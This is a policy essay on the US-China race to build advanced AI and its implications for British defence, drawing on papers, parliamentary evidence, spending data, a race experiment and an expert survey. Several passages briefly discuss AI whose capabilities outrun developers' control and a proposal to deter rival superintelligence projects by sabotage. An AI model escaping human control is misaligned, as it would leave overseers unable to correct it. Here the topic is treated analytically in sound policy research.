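In *Putting Artificial Intelligence (AI) at the heart of UK Defence* (2026), a letter to Ministry of Defence staff dated 10 June, the defence secretary, John Healey, and the ministry's most senior military and civilian leaders wrote that Britain "must adopt and exploit AI faster than our adversaries" or cede the advantage to them. They announced a task force to speed up work on intelligence analysis, planning and drone swarms, and asked staff to be bold. They also promised a legal and ethical framework, and work with the AI Security Institute on evaluating models. But if two rivals both aim to be the faster one, each will always have a reason to speed up further.

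### The larger claim from Washington

The UK Parliament's Defence Committee wrote in its 2025 report that AI could provide "a decisive advantage in military competition and conflict", by which it meant an edge in fighting. Some Americans go further and think that the first state to build very advanced AI could gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to impose its will on all others. If so, it would matter enormously which state got there first, and a careful democracy would have a duty to win.

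Official US bodies moved towards this view in stages. In 2021 the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, set up by Congress and chaired by Eric Schmidt, formerly of Google, warned that the United States was unprepared to defend itself or compete in the age of AI. In 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which also advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to AGI. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) quotes that recommendation alongside the Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025. The plan has "Winning the Race" in its title and calls it imperative that the United States and its allies win.

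The administration's later announcements fit this approach but add little argument for it. According to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026), President Trump signed an order on 29 September to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". Robles (2026) reports in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* that, on the same day, the vice president praised working with AI companies instead of regulating them.

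Leopold Aschenbrenner wrote in 2024 that superintelligence would give "a decisive economic and military advantage" and that the survival of the free world was at stake, though he also wanted the United States to use part of its lead to improve safety. The heads of OpenAI and Anthropic have said that a more democratic world depends on democracies developing AGI before authoritarian states do. Companies also have a commercial use for this argument. OpenAI, for example, has used the race with China to argue against rules on copyrighted material.

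The case for racing needs four premises:

1. The first state to control AGI gains an advantage that is large and lasts.
2. A rival such as China would misuse that advantage.
3. A careful country that is ahead can spend part of its lead on safety.
4. If the careful country held back, its rival would not.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, who also co-wrote the paper on the triple risk of an AI race, accept much of this for the sake of argument. They still conclude that racing is in nobody's interest, not even the likely winner's.

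### Would the winner dominate?

Supporters of racing tend to assume that AI will eventually become good enough to overpower anyone whose AI is weaker. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think the size of the gap may matter more. If AI improves in steps, a state at step 30 might dominate one at step 15 but not one at step 29.

A gap that wide would be hard to open and keep. A rival could steal the leading model. AI companies reach only about level two or three on a five-level security scale, where level five means keeping out a determined, well-resourced state. The rival could also train its own model on the leader's outputs, sabotage the leader's data centres or, if it were frightened enough, bomb them. Military power also depends on large numbers of weapons, and a country whose AI designs a better drone still needs factories to build it.

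The usual answer is that AI will soon improve itself. If each system quickly builds a better one, a lead of a few months could grow into an enormous gap. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reply that such rapid progress would also make it easier to lose control of the AI, and that a state that cannot control its AI would not dominate anyone. This will not persuade anyone who is confident that the winner could keep control. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum call none of these points conclusive, and they accept that AI may help companies learn to protect their models. They give good reason to doubt that a decisive strategic advantage is certain, but a government might race for even a small chance of one, or to deny that chance to a rival.

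### Misuse, and time for safety

*Against racing to AGI* is weakest against the premise about misuse. It accepts that an authoritarian state might use AGI to entrench its rule across the world, but argues that any person or group who controlled AGI might try to do the same, so an American victory would not end the danger. That is true, but someone who thinks the Chinese government is much more likely than the American one to abuse such power still has a reason to prefer that America wins.

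A better objection is that the same premise gives Beijing a reason to race. If the Chinese government expects the United States to abuse AGI, it may even have a reason to attack before the Americans build it. An American promise not to exploit the advantage would be hard to believe, because nobody could enforce it once the United States had AGI. The race becomes more dangerous as both governments grow more convinced that AGI would give a decisive strategic advantage.

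Supporters of racing argue that slowing AI development would also slow safety research, because researchers need to study the most capable models and can increasingly use them to do the research. OpenAI once planned to build an automated safety researcher, but disbanded the team working on it in 2024.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum answer that racing gives researchers less time to learn from each generation of models before a more dangerous one replaces it. If a generation normally stays at the frontier for a year and racing doubles the pace, researchers have six months, so they know less at every level of capability. This assumes that research takes a fixed amount of time. If models do most of the research, a faster generation of models could also do safety research faster, and the result would depend on how many of them a company assigned to safety. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum expect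 a racing company to assign most of them to making AI more capable. Some of the work cannot speed up much however good the models are, because parliaments need time to pass laws and rival governments need time to reach agreements.

Their other argument is that a race makes it harder for developers to stop. They use a simple model from the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in which AI is safe as long as its capabilities stay within the range that developers know how to handle. A test can show that capabilities are about to leave this range, but the result is useful only if developers can then stop.

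This argument is persuasive about a close race but much less so about a country with a comfortable lead. A country two years ahead could stop for a year after a bad test result and still be ahead, which is why Aschenbrenner wants a lead. To answer him, the authors have to rely on their doubts about whether any country can get that far ahead. Those doubts support their case, because a country that cannot build a large lead will have little time to spend on safety.

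### Would restraint be matched?

The most important premise of this view is that a rival would not hold back. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reply that no actor is bound to race, and that a country which races may convince its rival that it must race too. They do not say what a country should do if it were certain that its rival would race regardless, because they consider such certainty unrealistic. But governments must act on probabilities, so they need to know how likely a rival's restraint must be before holding back is worth trying.

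The paper's illustrative payoffs allow a rough answer. They give the value of each outcome to one of two states, starting with the view of those who favour racing and then adding the authors' objections one by one:

| | Neither races | Only this state races | Only its rival races | Both race |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The case for racing | 3 | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| After counting the dangers of a race | 3 | 4 | 0 | 1 |
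| After doubting the winner's advantage | 3 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| After adding the gains from cooperation and deterrence | 5 | 3 | 0 | 1 |

In the initial game, a state does better by racing whatever its rival does. It gets 4 instead of 3 if the rival holds back, and 2 instead of 0 if the rival races. Both therefore race and get 2 each, although they could have had 3. The paper then casts doubt on the winner's advantage and concludes that racing is no longer the dominant strategy. This is true only in a narrow sense. Under the revised payoffs, a state loses nothing by racing if its rival holds back (3 either way) and gains if its rival races (1 instead of 0), so it should race unless it is certain that its rival will hold back.

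The conclusion depends on the gains from cooperation. Let *p* be the probability that the rival holds back. With the final payoffs, holding back is worth 5*p* and racing is worth 3*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + 2*p*, so holding back is better when *p* is above one third. According to the paper, only the order of its numbers matters, so one third is only an illustration. The paper also does not assess how likely sufficient cooperation is, although its case against racing depends on that likelihood being reasonably high.

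They also undersell their case by setting the value of staying out while the rival races at 0. If the winner of a race cannot dominate the loser, staying out should be worth more than that. They note in a footnote that losing would then be much less frightening, but leave the 0 in place. If staying out were worth more than 1, holding back would be better whatever the rival did. The same would be true if a race between two reckless states were likely enough to kill everyone. Much of the dispute therefore depends on whether losing to China is worse than racing against it.

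The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026) reports that the president turned down these calls despite progress at a summit with Xi Jinping. His refusal makes cooperation less likely, but it is evidence about America's willingness to cooperate, not China's. A Chinese official could cite it to argue that the United States would not match China's restraint.

If cooperation fails, threats might still slow both sides. In 2025 Schmidt, who had chaired the 2021 commission, proposed with Dan Hendrycks and Alexandr Wang that states should deter one another from building superintelligence by threatening to disable any project that came close. States would use sabotage and cyber attacks first and missiles as a last resort. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think this might delay superintelligence, but they are unsure whether it is wise. As AI becomes cheaper to train, developers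 will eventually no longer need giant data centres that a rival could find and disable. Before then, a state might fire missiles at a data centre because it wrongly suspected that a rival was close to building superintelligence there.

### What the argument means for Britain

Britain does not build the leading models, so it cannot win the race that Washington describes. At most, the argument gives it a reason to hope the United States wins. The AI Action Plan speaks of the United States and its allies winning together, but whoever controlled the AI would have a decisive strategic advantage over everyone else, including allies.

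In its June letter, the Ministry of Defence promised to work with the American government to obtain the most advanced American models. Colonel Hugh Eaton, a British officer and consultant, had warned the parliamentary group about such reliance. According to APPG AI, he said that American technology companies were friendly for now but had no national obligation to Britain. He wanted open technical standards, so that British forces could connect with allies without depending on one supplier's system. Poland has gone further and trained its own language model on Polish computers. Measures like these would protect Britain if an American company or president withdrew access, but they would give it no influence over how fast the United States and China develop AI.

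Most of these objections do not refute the case for better weapons. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum define racing as trying to reach AGI first, and explicitly exclude the pursuit of ordinary advantages. They warn that autonomous weapons could make nuclear war more likely, but give no reason why a navy under drone attack should do without automatic defences. Britain could improve those defences without trying to build AGI.

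Sedwill urged investment in AI weapons, but he also wanted an "auditable assurance" that AGI would follow instructions and do no harm before it left the laboratory. Speed on weapons and caution about AGI become harder to separate once the armed forces use general-purpose models themselves. The ministry wants frontier models available at every level of secrecy as soon as possible. If the developer of such a model has cut corners to beat a rival, British forces will inherit the faults.

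## Whether states are in an AI arms race at all

People who want to slow the AI arms race and people who want Britain to move faster in it both assume it exists. Several experts who advised Parliament doubted this. If they were right, governments are freer to be careful than either side supposes, because a state loses little by holding back when its rival isn't racing.

### The sceptics' case

In May 2023 Lawrence Freedman warned the Artificial Intelligence in Weapons Systems Committee against technological determinism, the belief that technology determines how war develops. He said armies layer new technology on top of what they already have. In Ukraine some soldiers were fighting almost hand to hand in trenches, as in the First World War, while others used iPads and satellite links to aim artillery. Armies also run out of smart weapons quickly and go back to dumb ones, and an infantry company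 still needs shells to fire even when it knows exactly where the enemy is.

Freedman also worried about the belief in a decisive first blow, a surprise attack that solves every problem. In the 1870s, writers who imagined an invasion of Britain had the enemy begin by cutting the telegraph line. In the digital age, people came to fear an "electronic Pearl Harbour", a cyberattack that shuts down a whole country. Many expected one on 24 February 2022, when Russia invaded Ukraine. Freedman said the Russians did try, but failed because the defenders expected the attack and had prepared.

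This counts against Osborne's premise that whoever masters an AI technology first may gain an enormous advantage. If opponents usually adapt, being first is worth less. But Freedman's examples come from wars in which people on both sides did the adapting, so they are a poor guide to AI that improves faster than an opponent can respond. He also wondered whether a shortage of computing capacity might make AI progress peak, but progress has not peaked. And a government may race for a decisive first blow simply because it believes in one, a belief that Freedman's own history suggests recurs.

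Lord Clement-Jones asked Freedman why there was so much talk of an AI arms race and so few autonomous weapons. Another witness, Keith Dear, had been unable to name a major AI project at the Ministry of Defence. Freedman replied that the phrase assumes everybody is trying to do the same thing. Sometimes they are, but he thought it more important that competing states try to neutralise each other's capabilities, as hackers and network defenders do every day. In Ukraine, jamming had made some of the more sophisticated drones much less useful, while cheap commercial ones, many of them Chinese, were doing well.

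MPs heard a similar complaint about civilian AI in April 2026, at the Business and Trade Committee's session *Artificial Intelligence, business and the future of the workforce* (2026). When Sarah Edwards, in the chair, asked two professors to describe the global race in frontier AI, neither liked the description. Neil Lawrence of Cambridge said that a race has one winner and several losers, and that the idea distracts Britain from problems in health, social care and education. Wendy Hall of Southampton, who had served on the UN's AI advisory body, blamed the press, saying "that is how people like to portray it". She also blamed AI companies, saying their hype since ChatGPT had created a race among them. Edwards later summed up by saying, "We do not think we are in a race".

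Hall thought China was, for the moment, "acting as the good guy", because it supported the UN's work on governing AI and its companies released many models openly, though she had no doubt that it also used AI for military purposes. Open release is some evidence against an arms race, since states do not normally give rivals the plans of their best weapons, but a company that is behind has a commercial reason to give its models away, and the Chinese armed forces can use an open model as easily as anyone else.

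Hall and Lawrence both wanted Britain to concentrate on adoption, so that businesses and public bodies learn to use AI well. Paul Scharre, an American defence analyst who used to work at the Pentagon, supports this with historical evidence in *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021). He compares AI to electricity rather than to a missile. Countries that put a general-purpose technology to wide use become richer, and can then afford more military power of every kind. Britain and Germany, which industrialised early, more than doubled their output per head between 1830 and 1890, while Russia's grew by 7%. WiredGov's press notice *Middle Powers Must Win the AI Deployment Race* (2026) adds that a model close to the most advanced is good enough for most purposes, except for some military tasks in which milliseconds count.

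This is a good reply to the claim that the country with the best model wins everything, but countries can also race to adopt AI. In an interview with Luisa Rodriguez, Scharre described the rivalry between the United States and China as an "adoption competition", and the British defence secretary wants Britain to adopt AI faster than its adversaries. For weapons, hasty adoption is more worrying than hasty development, because an untested weapon harms few people until an army fields it.

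### Can talk of a race start one?

Some sceptics think that talk of an AI race can help to create one. Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, two Cambridge researchers, made this argument in 2018 in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*. A government that believes it is in a race may mistake a rival's ordinary research for a bid for dominance, stop cooperating and speed up its own work. The rival then has a reason to speed up too.

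*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes a stronger version of this view, which holds that the race between the United States and China began as "a fiction" that almost nobody outside the West promotes, and that the real race to AGI is among American companies. *The AI Arms Race and economic security* (2026), an essay from Cambridge's Bennett School of Public Policy, suggests how the mistake arises. The leading companies are close to a zero-sum fight for market share, which makes it tempting, but misleading, to think the same of their countries.

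American leaders seem to have acted on the belief that they were racing China. *The three main doctrines* quotes Axios journalists as saying that in their private conversations with President Biden's senior officials, "every risk was calculated to keep China from beating us". Lawfare reports that Vice President Vance feared a pause for safety could leave Americans "enslaved to P.R.C.-mediated A.I." There is much less evidence that Chinese leaders sped up because of what Americans said. Rendall and colleagues think that China does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence, and they treat a provoked race as something the United States can still avoid.

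### American money for autonomous weapons

Scharre's main objection to the phrase "arms race" is about spending. He uses a definition from the political scientist Michael Wallace, who in 1979 reserved the term for cases where competition between countries makes their military spending grow abnormally fast at the same time. Spending normally grows by 4 or 5% a year after inflation, but in an arms race it grows by more than 10%, and can grow by 20 or 25%. Bloomberg Government estimated that the United States spent about $5 billion on AI research for defence in the 2020 financial year, which was roughly 0.7% of the Pentagon's budget. Scharre, who put the share at about 1% in the interview with Rodriguez, concluded that there was no AI arms race.

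He called the competition a security dilemma rather than an arms race, but thought it could still push armies to automate faster than they would like. Even if he is right about the term, that does not answer Osborne's warning, because her third premise requires only that competitors feel under pressure.

Wallace's test is also imprecise for AI, because he measured whole military budgets. If two armies each scrapped tanks to pay for drones because the other had done so, they would be racing in drones without spending any more overall. A small share of a budget can also grow very quickly. Detecting a race in military AI would require knowing how fast each side's spending on it is growing, and why.

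American spending plans have grown. Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Seeks $75 Billion for Drones in Record Budget Ask* (2026) reports that the request for the 2027 financial year included $54.6 billion for one office, the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, which had received $225.9 million the year before. The whole request was $1.5 trillion, 42% more than the current year's budget. Growth of that size would be far above Wallace's threshold.

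But a Pentagon official told Task & Purpose that $53.6 billion of the office's figure was for "all unmanned efforts", including training and maintenance. Some of the increase may therefore come from counting scattered programmes together, and many drones fly by remote control with little or no AI.

Congress also seems unlikely to provide most of the money. Breaking Defense's *Pentagon officials broadly detail $55 billion drone plan under DAWG* (2026) reports that only $1 billion of the request was in the base budget. The rest depended on reconciliation, a procedure that lets the Senate pass a spending bill by a simple majority. Beinart's *Coons* (2026) reports that by 23 November Chris Coons, the senior Democrat on the Senate's defence spending subcommittee, thought Congress was "out of time" for such a bill and the final defence budget would be closer to $1 trillion. If Coons is right, total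 spending will hardly grow.

The Republican senators' own draft bill, summarised in the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Defense, 2027*, would give the office an extra $3 billion as part of $6.2 billion for drones and defences against them. The $3 billion alone is about 13 times what the office got in 2026, so this spending would grow abnormally fast even under this much smaller plan, which Congress had not yet passed in late November. Still, the $6.2 billion is only about 0.6% of the bill, and the $47.2 billion for munitions is a better candidate for an arms race.

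The office took over from Replicator, a programme the Pentagon launched in 2023 to field thousands of cheap, expendable drones. Defense One (2026) describes Replicator as a strategic counter to China, which makes it a better example of a state arming itself because of a rival than anything Osborne told MPs. However, American officials presented it as an answer to China's advantage in numbers of ships, missiles and people, so they were reacting more to the Chinese armed forces as a whole than to Chinese AI. By 2025 the programme had stalled, with critics in Congress and no permanent home or steady funding, and the Pentagon dissolved it late that year. If the US government had felt it was in a desperate race, it would probably have given the programme a permanent home sooner.

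The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027* gives the senators' reasons: the threat from China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, which it calls "increasingly aligned adversaries", low stocks of munitions, and the armed forces' slowness to absorb the lessons of recent wars. Competition with China is plainly one of the causes of American spending, but the documents do not give enough detail to work out how much of the spending it explains.

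### What China says it wants

An arms race needs at least two countries, and it is much harder to see what China is doing.

In 2017 the State Council, China's cabinet, published its *New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan*, which aims to make China the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. Most of the plan concerns industry and research, including a target of more than 1 trillion yuan a year for the core AI industry. But the State Council also called AI a new focus of international competition, said that developed countries saw it as a matter of national security, and wanted civilian and military researchers to share their work. Four years later the American commission chaired by Eric Schmidt cited China's ambition to lead in AI as a reason for the United States to compete. Each government has pointed to foreign plans to justify its own, although these were plans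 for whole economies.

The Chinese government came closer to describing an arms race in its 2019 defence white paper, *China's National Defense in the New Era*. It accused the United States of pursuing absolute military superiority, wrote that China's forces lagged far behind the world's leading militaries, and expected "intelligent warfare" to arrive soon. It thus explained its military modernisation partly by what its rival was doing, as the definition requires. But the passage covers the armed forces in general, and governments publish white papers partly to justify spending they already want.

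Chinese strategists call building AI into the armed forces "intelligentisation". Speeding it up is one of their goals for 2027, the centenary of the People's Liberation Army, but they have published no figure for drones or automated units that an outsider could check. The State Council's civilian targets are more precise. Its "AI Plus" policy of August 2025 calls for more than 70% take-up of AI agents and smart devices by 2027, and more than 90% by 2030. These targets are for adoption, not superintelligence, which fits Hall and Lawrence's view of what the competition is about. They do not rule out a secret military programme, since no government would announce one in an industrial policy.

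Estimates of what China spends on military AI are old and incomplete. *Harnessed Lightning* (2021), by Ryan Fedasiuk and colleagues at Georgetown University, estimates from public purchasing records from 2020 that the Chinese armed forces were spending more than $1.6 billion a year on AI. That was a little under 1% of the official defence budget, much like the American share at the time. But the American figure covers research, while the Chinese one covers mostly purchases and omits secret contracts. China's official defence budget grew by 7.2% in each of 2023, 2024 and 2025, which is faster than the rate Wallace treats as normal but slower than the rate he associates with an arms race. Many foreign analysts believe that China's true defence spending is well above the official figure.

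Better records might not settle whether states are racing. Rendall and colleagues point out that nobody can count AI the way they count planes or missiles, and that tests of what AI can do are imprecise, so two governments may disagree about which of them is ahead. The British Ministry of Defence told peers that it could hardly work out even its own spending on AI. An American planner who cannot tell whether China is racing may assume so to be safe. A Chinese planner has the same problem, and also hears more alarming rhetoric from the other side. The two countries could therefore start an arms race without either having good evidence that the other had begun one.

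### What other armies learned from Ukraine

Action and reaction are easier to see in the war between Russia and Ukraine. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang, 2026) describes Ukraine's Avengers system, which scans drone footage and flags about 12,000 Russian targets a week. Russia's Lancet attack drones carry small Nvidia computers that recognise a target in the last phase of flight. When Lord Fairfax asked Freedman in May 2023 whether drones in Ukraine were identifying and attacking targets by themselves, Freedman answered, "It just does not happen", but the Lancet comes close. Nobody has yet fielded fully autonomous swarms, though Kempkey and colleagues write that the war has cut development time for new systems from years to months.

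This is the contest of measure and countermeasure that Freedman thought most important, here between jamming and drones that can work without a radio link. Huntington's definition would exclude it, but only because he was writing about peacetime and these two countries are at war.

Kempkey and colleagues report that as drones proved decisive in Ukraine, armed forces elsewhere moved money into autonomous systems, defences against drones and AI for command and control. China, Russia, Iran and North Korea now exchange battlefield lessons and coordinate their purchases. China supplies an estimated 80% of the critical electronics in Russian drones, and North Korea has agreed to send up to 12,000 workers to a Russian factory that builds them.

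A state that buys a weapon because it worked in somebody else's war is not necessarily reacting to a rival. If every army bought better radios after the same war, few people would call it an arms race, but it could become one if neighbours responded to each other's purchases by buying more. Kempkey and colleagues think it close to certain that wars like the one in Ukraine speed up the development and spread of military AI, but they leave open whether this leads to a real arms race between great powers or only to parallel modernisation. They also suspect that much of the investment in autonomous systems may have little to do with any particular war.

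Whether an arms race develops may depend on which lesson governments draw from Ukraine, where cheap drones and constant surveillance have inflicted heavy losses on massed tank attacks. If drones mainly help defenders, a state can buy many of them without alarming its neighbour. But a 2026 RAND report, which Kempkey and colleagues cite, suggests that large numbers of uncrewed systems may become better value as the systems get cheaper and more capable. Leaders who conclude that numbers decide wars will want to produce more than their rivals, which would be an ordinary arms race.

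### Data centres and chips

Most of the money in civilian AI comes from companies seeking a profit. *AI and Arms Races*, from the American think tank CEPA, points out that the leading companies are not building weapons, and that people can support any account of the race by choosing the right statistics.

Comparisons of Chinese and American computing capacity differ widely. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (November 2026), by the research group Epoch AI, estimates that Huawei's site at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, one of the largest in China, has about 7% of the computing capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest in the world. Yet *Modeling AI-Driven Production and Competitiveness* (2025) cites a Chinese institute, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, which credits China with about 39% of the world's computing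 capacity for AI and the United States with 31%.

The figures measure different things and could both be roughly right. China may have a lot of capacity spread over many smaller sites, or the institute may count older and weaker chips. Total capacity matters most for a country that wants its businesses to use AI every day. The largest sites are probably a better guide to which country can train the most capable model first, and the United States is far ahead on that measure.

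Neither figure shows a state reacting to its rival. SpaceX competes with OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, and would have wanted a huge data centre even if China had no AI companies. Huawei sells computing power to Chinese customers, who would want it whatever the Pentagon did. The state is more visibly involved in China, where the state-owned Bank of China has announced 1 trillion yuan of investment in AI, but a government may support a growing industry to boost the economy.

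The 7% also does not prove that China is not racing, because a country racing as hard as it could with too few chips might look much like one that was not racing at all. Epoch AI explains the gap by noting that China has abundant energy, but Huawei makes far fewer chips than Nvidia, and its best ones use more energy for the same work.

The chips are scarce partly because the United States has restricted exports of the most advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, citing Chinese military modernisation as a reason. This is the clearest civilian evidence of one state acting because of the other. However, the Bennett School essay notes that the Trump administration has repeatedly reversed itself on trade in chips, which suggests that commercial interests have sometimes outweighed the fear of China.

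Smugglers have also got around the restrictions. PBS News reported in *3 takeaways from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* that on 3 December 2026 Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, told senators he now believed computers with Nvidia chips were being smuggled. He said Nvidia had complied with the rules. Smuggling shows that someone in China wants the chips badly enough to break American law, but the buyer could be a business, which would want them as much as an army would.

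China proposed its own controls on AI exports on 16 October 2026. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* reports that the draft covers 23 AI technologies, including some involving models, agents and computing clusters. A Chinese company would need permission to deploy a restricted model abroad, but foreigners could still use it through a website or an app. Technology already public through open-source releases or papers would be exempt. The commerce ministry said that most AI technology would stay freely exportable and that one aim was to prevent misuse.

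The timing and the choice of instrument suggest China was responding to the United States, though the ministry's explanation could also be true. But a government that regarded these models as weapons would be unlikely to let its rivals use them through a website. The draft looks more like an attempt to keep valuable know-how in China, and perhaps to gain bargaining power.

Export controls do not fit the usual definition of an arms race, because they add nothing to a state's own arsenal. They are closer to Freedman's contest in which each side tries to neutralise what the other has. They can still lead to a build-up. A Chinese government that cannot count on buying American chips has a strong reason to fund its own chip factories, whether it wants the chips for hospitals or for missiles. American officials may then see those factories as evidence that China was racing all along.

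For that reason, China's behaviour while chips are scarce is weak evidence of its intentions. If Huawei's output catches up and Chinese companies still use most of their chips to serve customers rather than to train ever more capable models, the sceptics' case will be much stronger than it is now. It will be much weaker if China instead builds a data centre the size of Colossus 2 and the army starts using it.

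## Evidence on whether competition reduces safety work

Osborne's third premise is that competitors under pressure take less care. The formal models explain why they might, but cannot show that real people behave that way. The ideal test would compare the same developer with and without a rival over the same period. Because that is impossible, researchers have had to rely on experiments with volunteers, expert opinion, and what companies have said and done.

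### A race between volunteers

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, came closest to a controlled test. Between June 2024 and July 2025 they recruited 471 people through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research, and 340 of them finished. The participants were 28 years old on average, and 44% were South African. Each earned £2 for about 20 minutes, plus a bonus of up to £5 depending on their own and others' choices.

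Participants played in pairs, each as a company in a race for "technological supremacy". In every round, both players chose simultaneously whether to develop their technology safely or unsafely. A safe choice moved a player forward one step, while an unsafe choice moved them one and a half steps and earned more immediately. The game had a 20% chance of ending after each round from the fifth onward, for an average of nine rounds. The player who had gone furthest won 100 points, worth £2, and tied players shared them.

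The winner might then suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the game. The chance of this rose with the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen unsafe development, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. Losers faced no such risk. For a game of nine rounds, the rules imply these expected earnings, in points:

| How a player and the rival behave | Maximum risk 10% | Maximum risk 60% | Maximum risk 90% |
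|---|---|---|---|
| Both always safe | 59 | 59 | 59 |
| Both always unsafe | 61 | 27 | 7 |
| Player unsafe once, rival always safe | 109 | 103 | 99 |
| Player always safe, rival always unsafe | 5 | 5 | 5 |

Two reckless players do about as well as two careful ones when the maximum risk is 10%, but they lose nearly everything that careful players would have earned when it is 90%. Even at a 90% maximum, playing one unsafe round against a careful rival is well worth the risk, because it carries a 10% chance of a setback and gives a half-step lead, which is enough to win the whole prize.

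The researchers preregistered two main predictions. They expected people to be more careful when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, and they expected people's appetite for risk, measured by a choice among six gambles, to predict how they played. Neither prediction held. Participants chose unsafe development in 56% of decisions in both groups, and their choice of gamble did not predict how they played. The researchers later added a group with a maximum risk of 10%, whose members chose unsafe development in 64% of decisions. The difference from the other groups, which one caption in the paper reverses, is small to moderate (about a third of a standard deviation) and only just statistically significant.

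The results supported neither prediction, so Fernández Domingos and Han looked for other patterns. The clearest was imitation. If the rival had just chosen unsafe development, the odds that a participant would do so were about 2.4 times as high, enough to raise a 50% chance to about 70%. A participant's first choice also predicted later ones to some extent.

The evidence for the claim in the paper's title, that falling behind drives unsafe development, is weaker. After a round in which both players had been safe, each step that a participant was behind raised the odds of an unsafe choice by about a third. This result is barely significant in one version of the analysis (*p* = 0.048) and not significant when the participant's first choice is left out. After a round in which both players had been unsafe, the estimated effect was reversed, and the player in front was slightly more likely to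 take risks again. Position in the race may matter, but the experiment gives more support to the simpler idea that people tend to do what their rival has just done.

The evidence for imitation also needs some caution. The researchers' preregistered statistical model allows some pairs to be more reckless than others throughout. In that model, the effect of the rival's last move is smaller and narrowly misses statistical significance for participants who had just been safe themselves. The adjustment might be too strict, because two players who provoke each other would also end up as a reckless pair. The researchers warn that their results are associations and do not isolate the causal effect of one move.

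A more basic limitation is that everyone in the experiment had a rival. Without a group that developed the technology alone, nobody can tell how much of the 56% was due to competition and how much to the higher payment for each unsafe choice. The experiment therefore measures how people behave once they are competing, and does not test Osborne's third premise.

The experiment is a poor guide to states for other reasons too. The participants were individuals playing as companies, with a few pounds at stake. A setback hurt only the player who had taken the risk, whereas the argument about catastrophe mostly concerns harm to everyone else. After every round, the players also saw exactly what their rival had chosen, how far it had got and how much risk it had built up. No defence ministry knows that much about how a rival tests its weapons. If states imitate one another, they will often be copying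 what they imagine their rivals are doing, as the teams did in the RAND war game that Kenneth Payne described to peers.

The game suggests that competitors can behave recklessly without enjoying risk, since participants' attitudes to gambling made no difference to how they played. Participants were also more likely to make a safe or a risky move if their rival had just made the same one, so a country or company that acts safely first has some reason to hope that its rivals will follow.

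### What 272 experts expect

Expert opinion is weaker evidence, but it covers the real world. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) surveyed 272 specialists from 37 countries in three rounds between September and November 2025. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's answers and reasons, and may then revise their own. The survey covered 24 risks. For each risk they said they knew about, the experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, according to how likely they thought each level was by 2030. Of the 272 experts, 68 claimed expertise in "competitive dynamics".

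Competitive dynamics tied with dangerous AI capabilities and with weapons and cyberattacks as the most severe risks, each scoring 3.49 out of 5. The scores were extremely close, with the fifth risk at 3.44. The experts gave competitive dynamics an average 16.6% chance of causing catastrophic harm if companies and governments carried on as they were, compared with roughly 21% for each of the two risks it tied with. When Saeri and colleagues asked all the experts, rather than only those with relevant expertise, to name the three risks that worried them most, competitive dynamics was not among the five most common answers.

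The 16.6% chance of catastrophe in five years includes outcomes other than mass death. A risk counted as catastrophic if it killed more than a million people, cost more than $100 billion, or did comparable damage to democracy or privacy. One participant, discussing unemployment, pointed out that this standard could be met if a million software engineers earning $100,000 a year lost their jobs for a year, even while society as a whole was flourishing. Earlier tournaments used a threshold of 800 million deaths, and their forecasters put the chance of such a catastrophe by 2030 at between 0.01% and 0.35%.

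The experts also disagreed most about the extreme outcomes. Their typical expectations were fairly close, but some thought catastrophe much more likely than others did. The statistical margin around the 16.6% average, from 12.0% to 21.6%, shows only how uncertain that average is, not how much the experts disagreed.

The experts differed more visibly in their written comments. One expected companies to release models even when they knew that serious harm was probable, as car and chemical firms had done before. Another thought a little coordination would be enough to ease the race. For example, developers could jointly own an insurance company and police one another through it. This expert was less confident about rivalry between countries. The average estimate supports some optimism, because the experts thought practical, affordable measures would cut the chance of catastrophe from competitive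 dynamics to about 7%, one of the largest falls for any risk. Saeri and colleagues caution that a risk with a high starting figure has further to fall, and they left each expert to imagine what the measures would be.

The survey defined competitive dynamics as a race between "AI developers or state-like actors" that raises the risk of unsafe releases. Some experts may have been thinking only of companies such as OpenAI and Google, and others of the US and China. Their answers don't show which, and this limits what the survey can show about military rivalry. The definition also assumed that racing makes unsafe releases more likely, so the experts were judging how bad the result would be, not whether racing has that effect.

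The panel is also not wholly independent of the research described earlier. The study's contributing authors, many of whom took part as experts, include The Anh Han, who co-wrote the race experiment, and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who warned in 2018 about talk of an AI race. Only about 4% of the panel worked for a leading AI company and 5% for a government, so few were in a position to see safety decisions made under pressure. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that people who volunteer for a survey on AI risk may also be more worried than others in their field.

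The International AI Safety Report 2026, written by a large group of scientists led by Yoshua Bengio and backed by about 30 countries, is more guarded. It found that the pace of development can create pressure to put speed ahead of managing risk, and that developers have reasons to keep important information to themselves. The report is a careful summary of other people's research, and its finding about pressure leaves open how often companies give in to it.

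### What former staff told MPs

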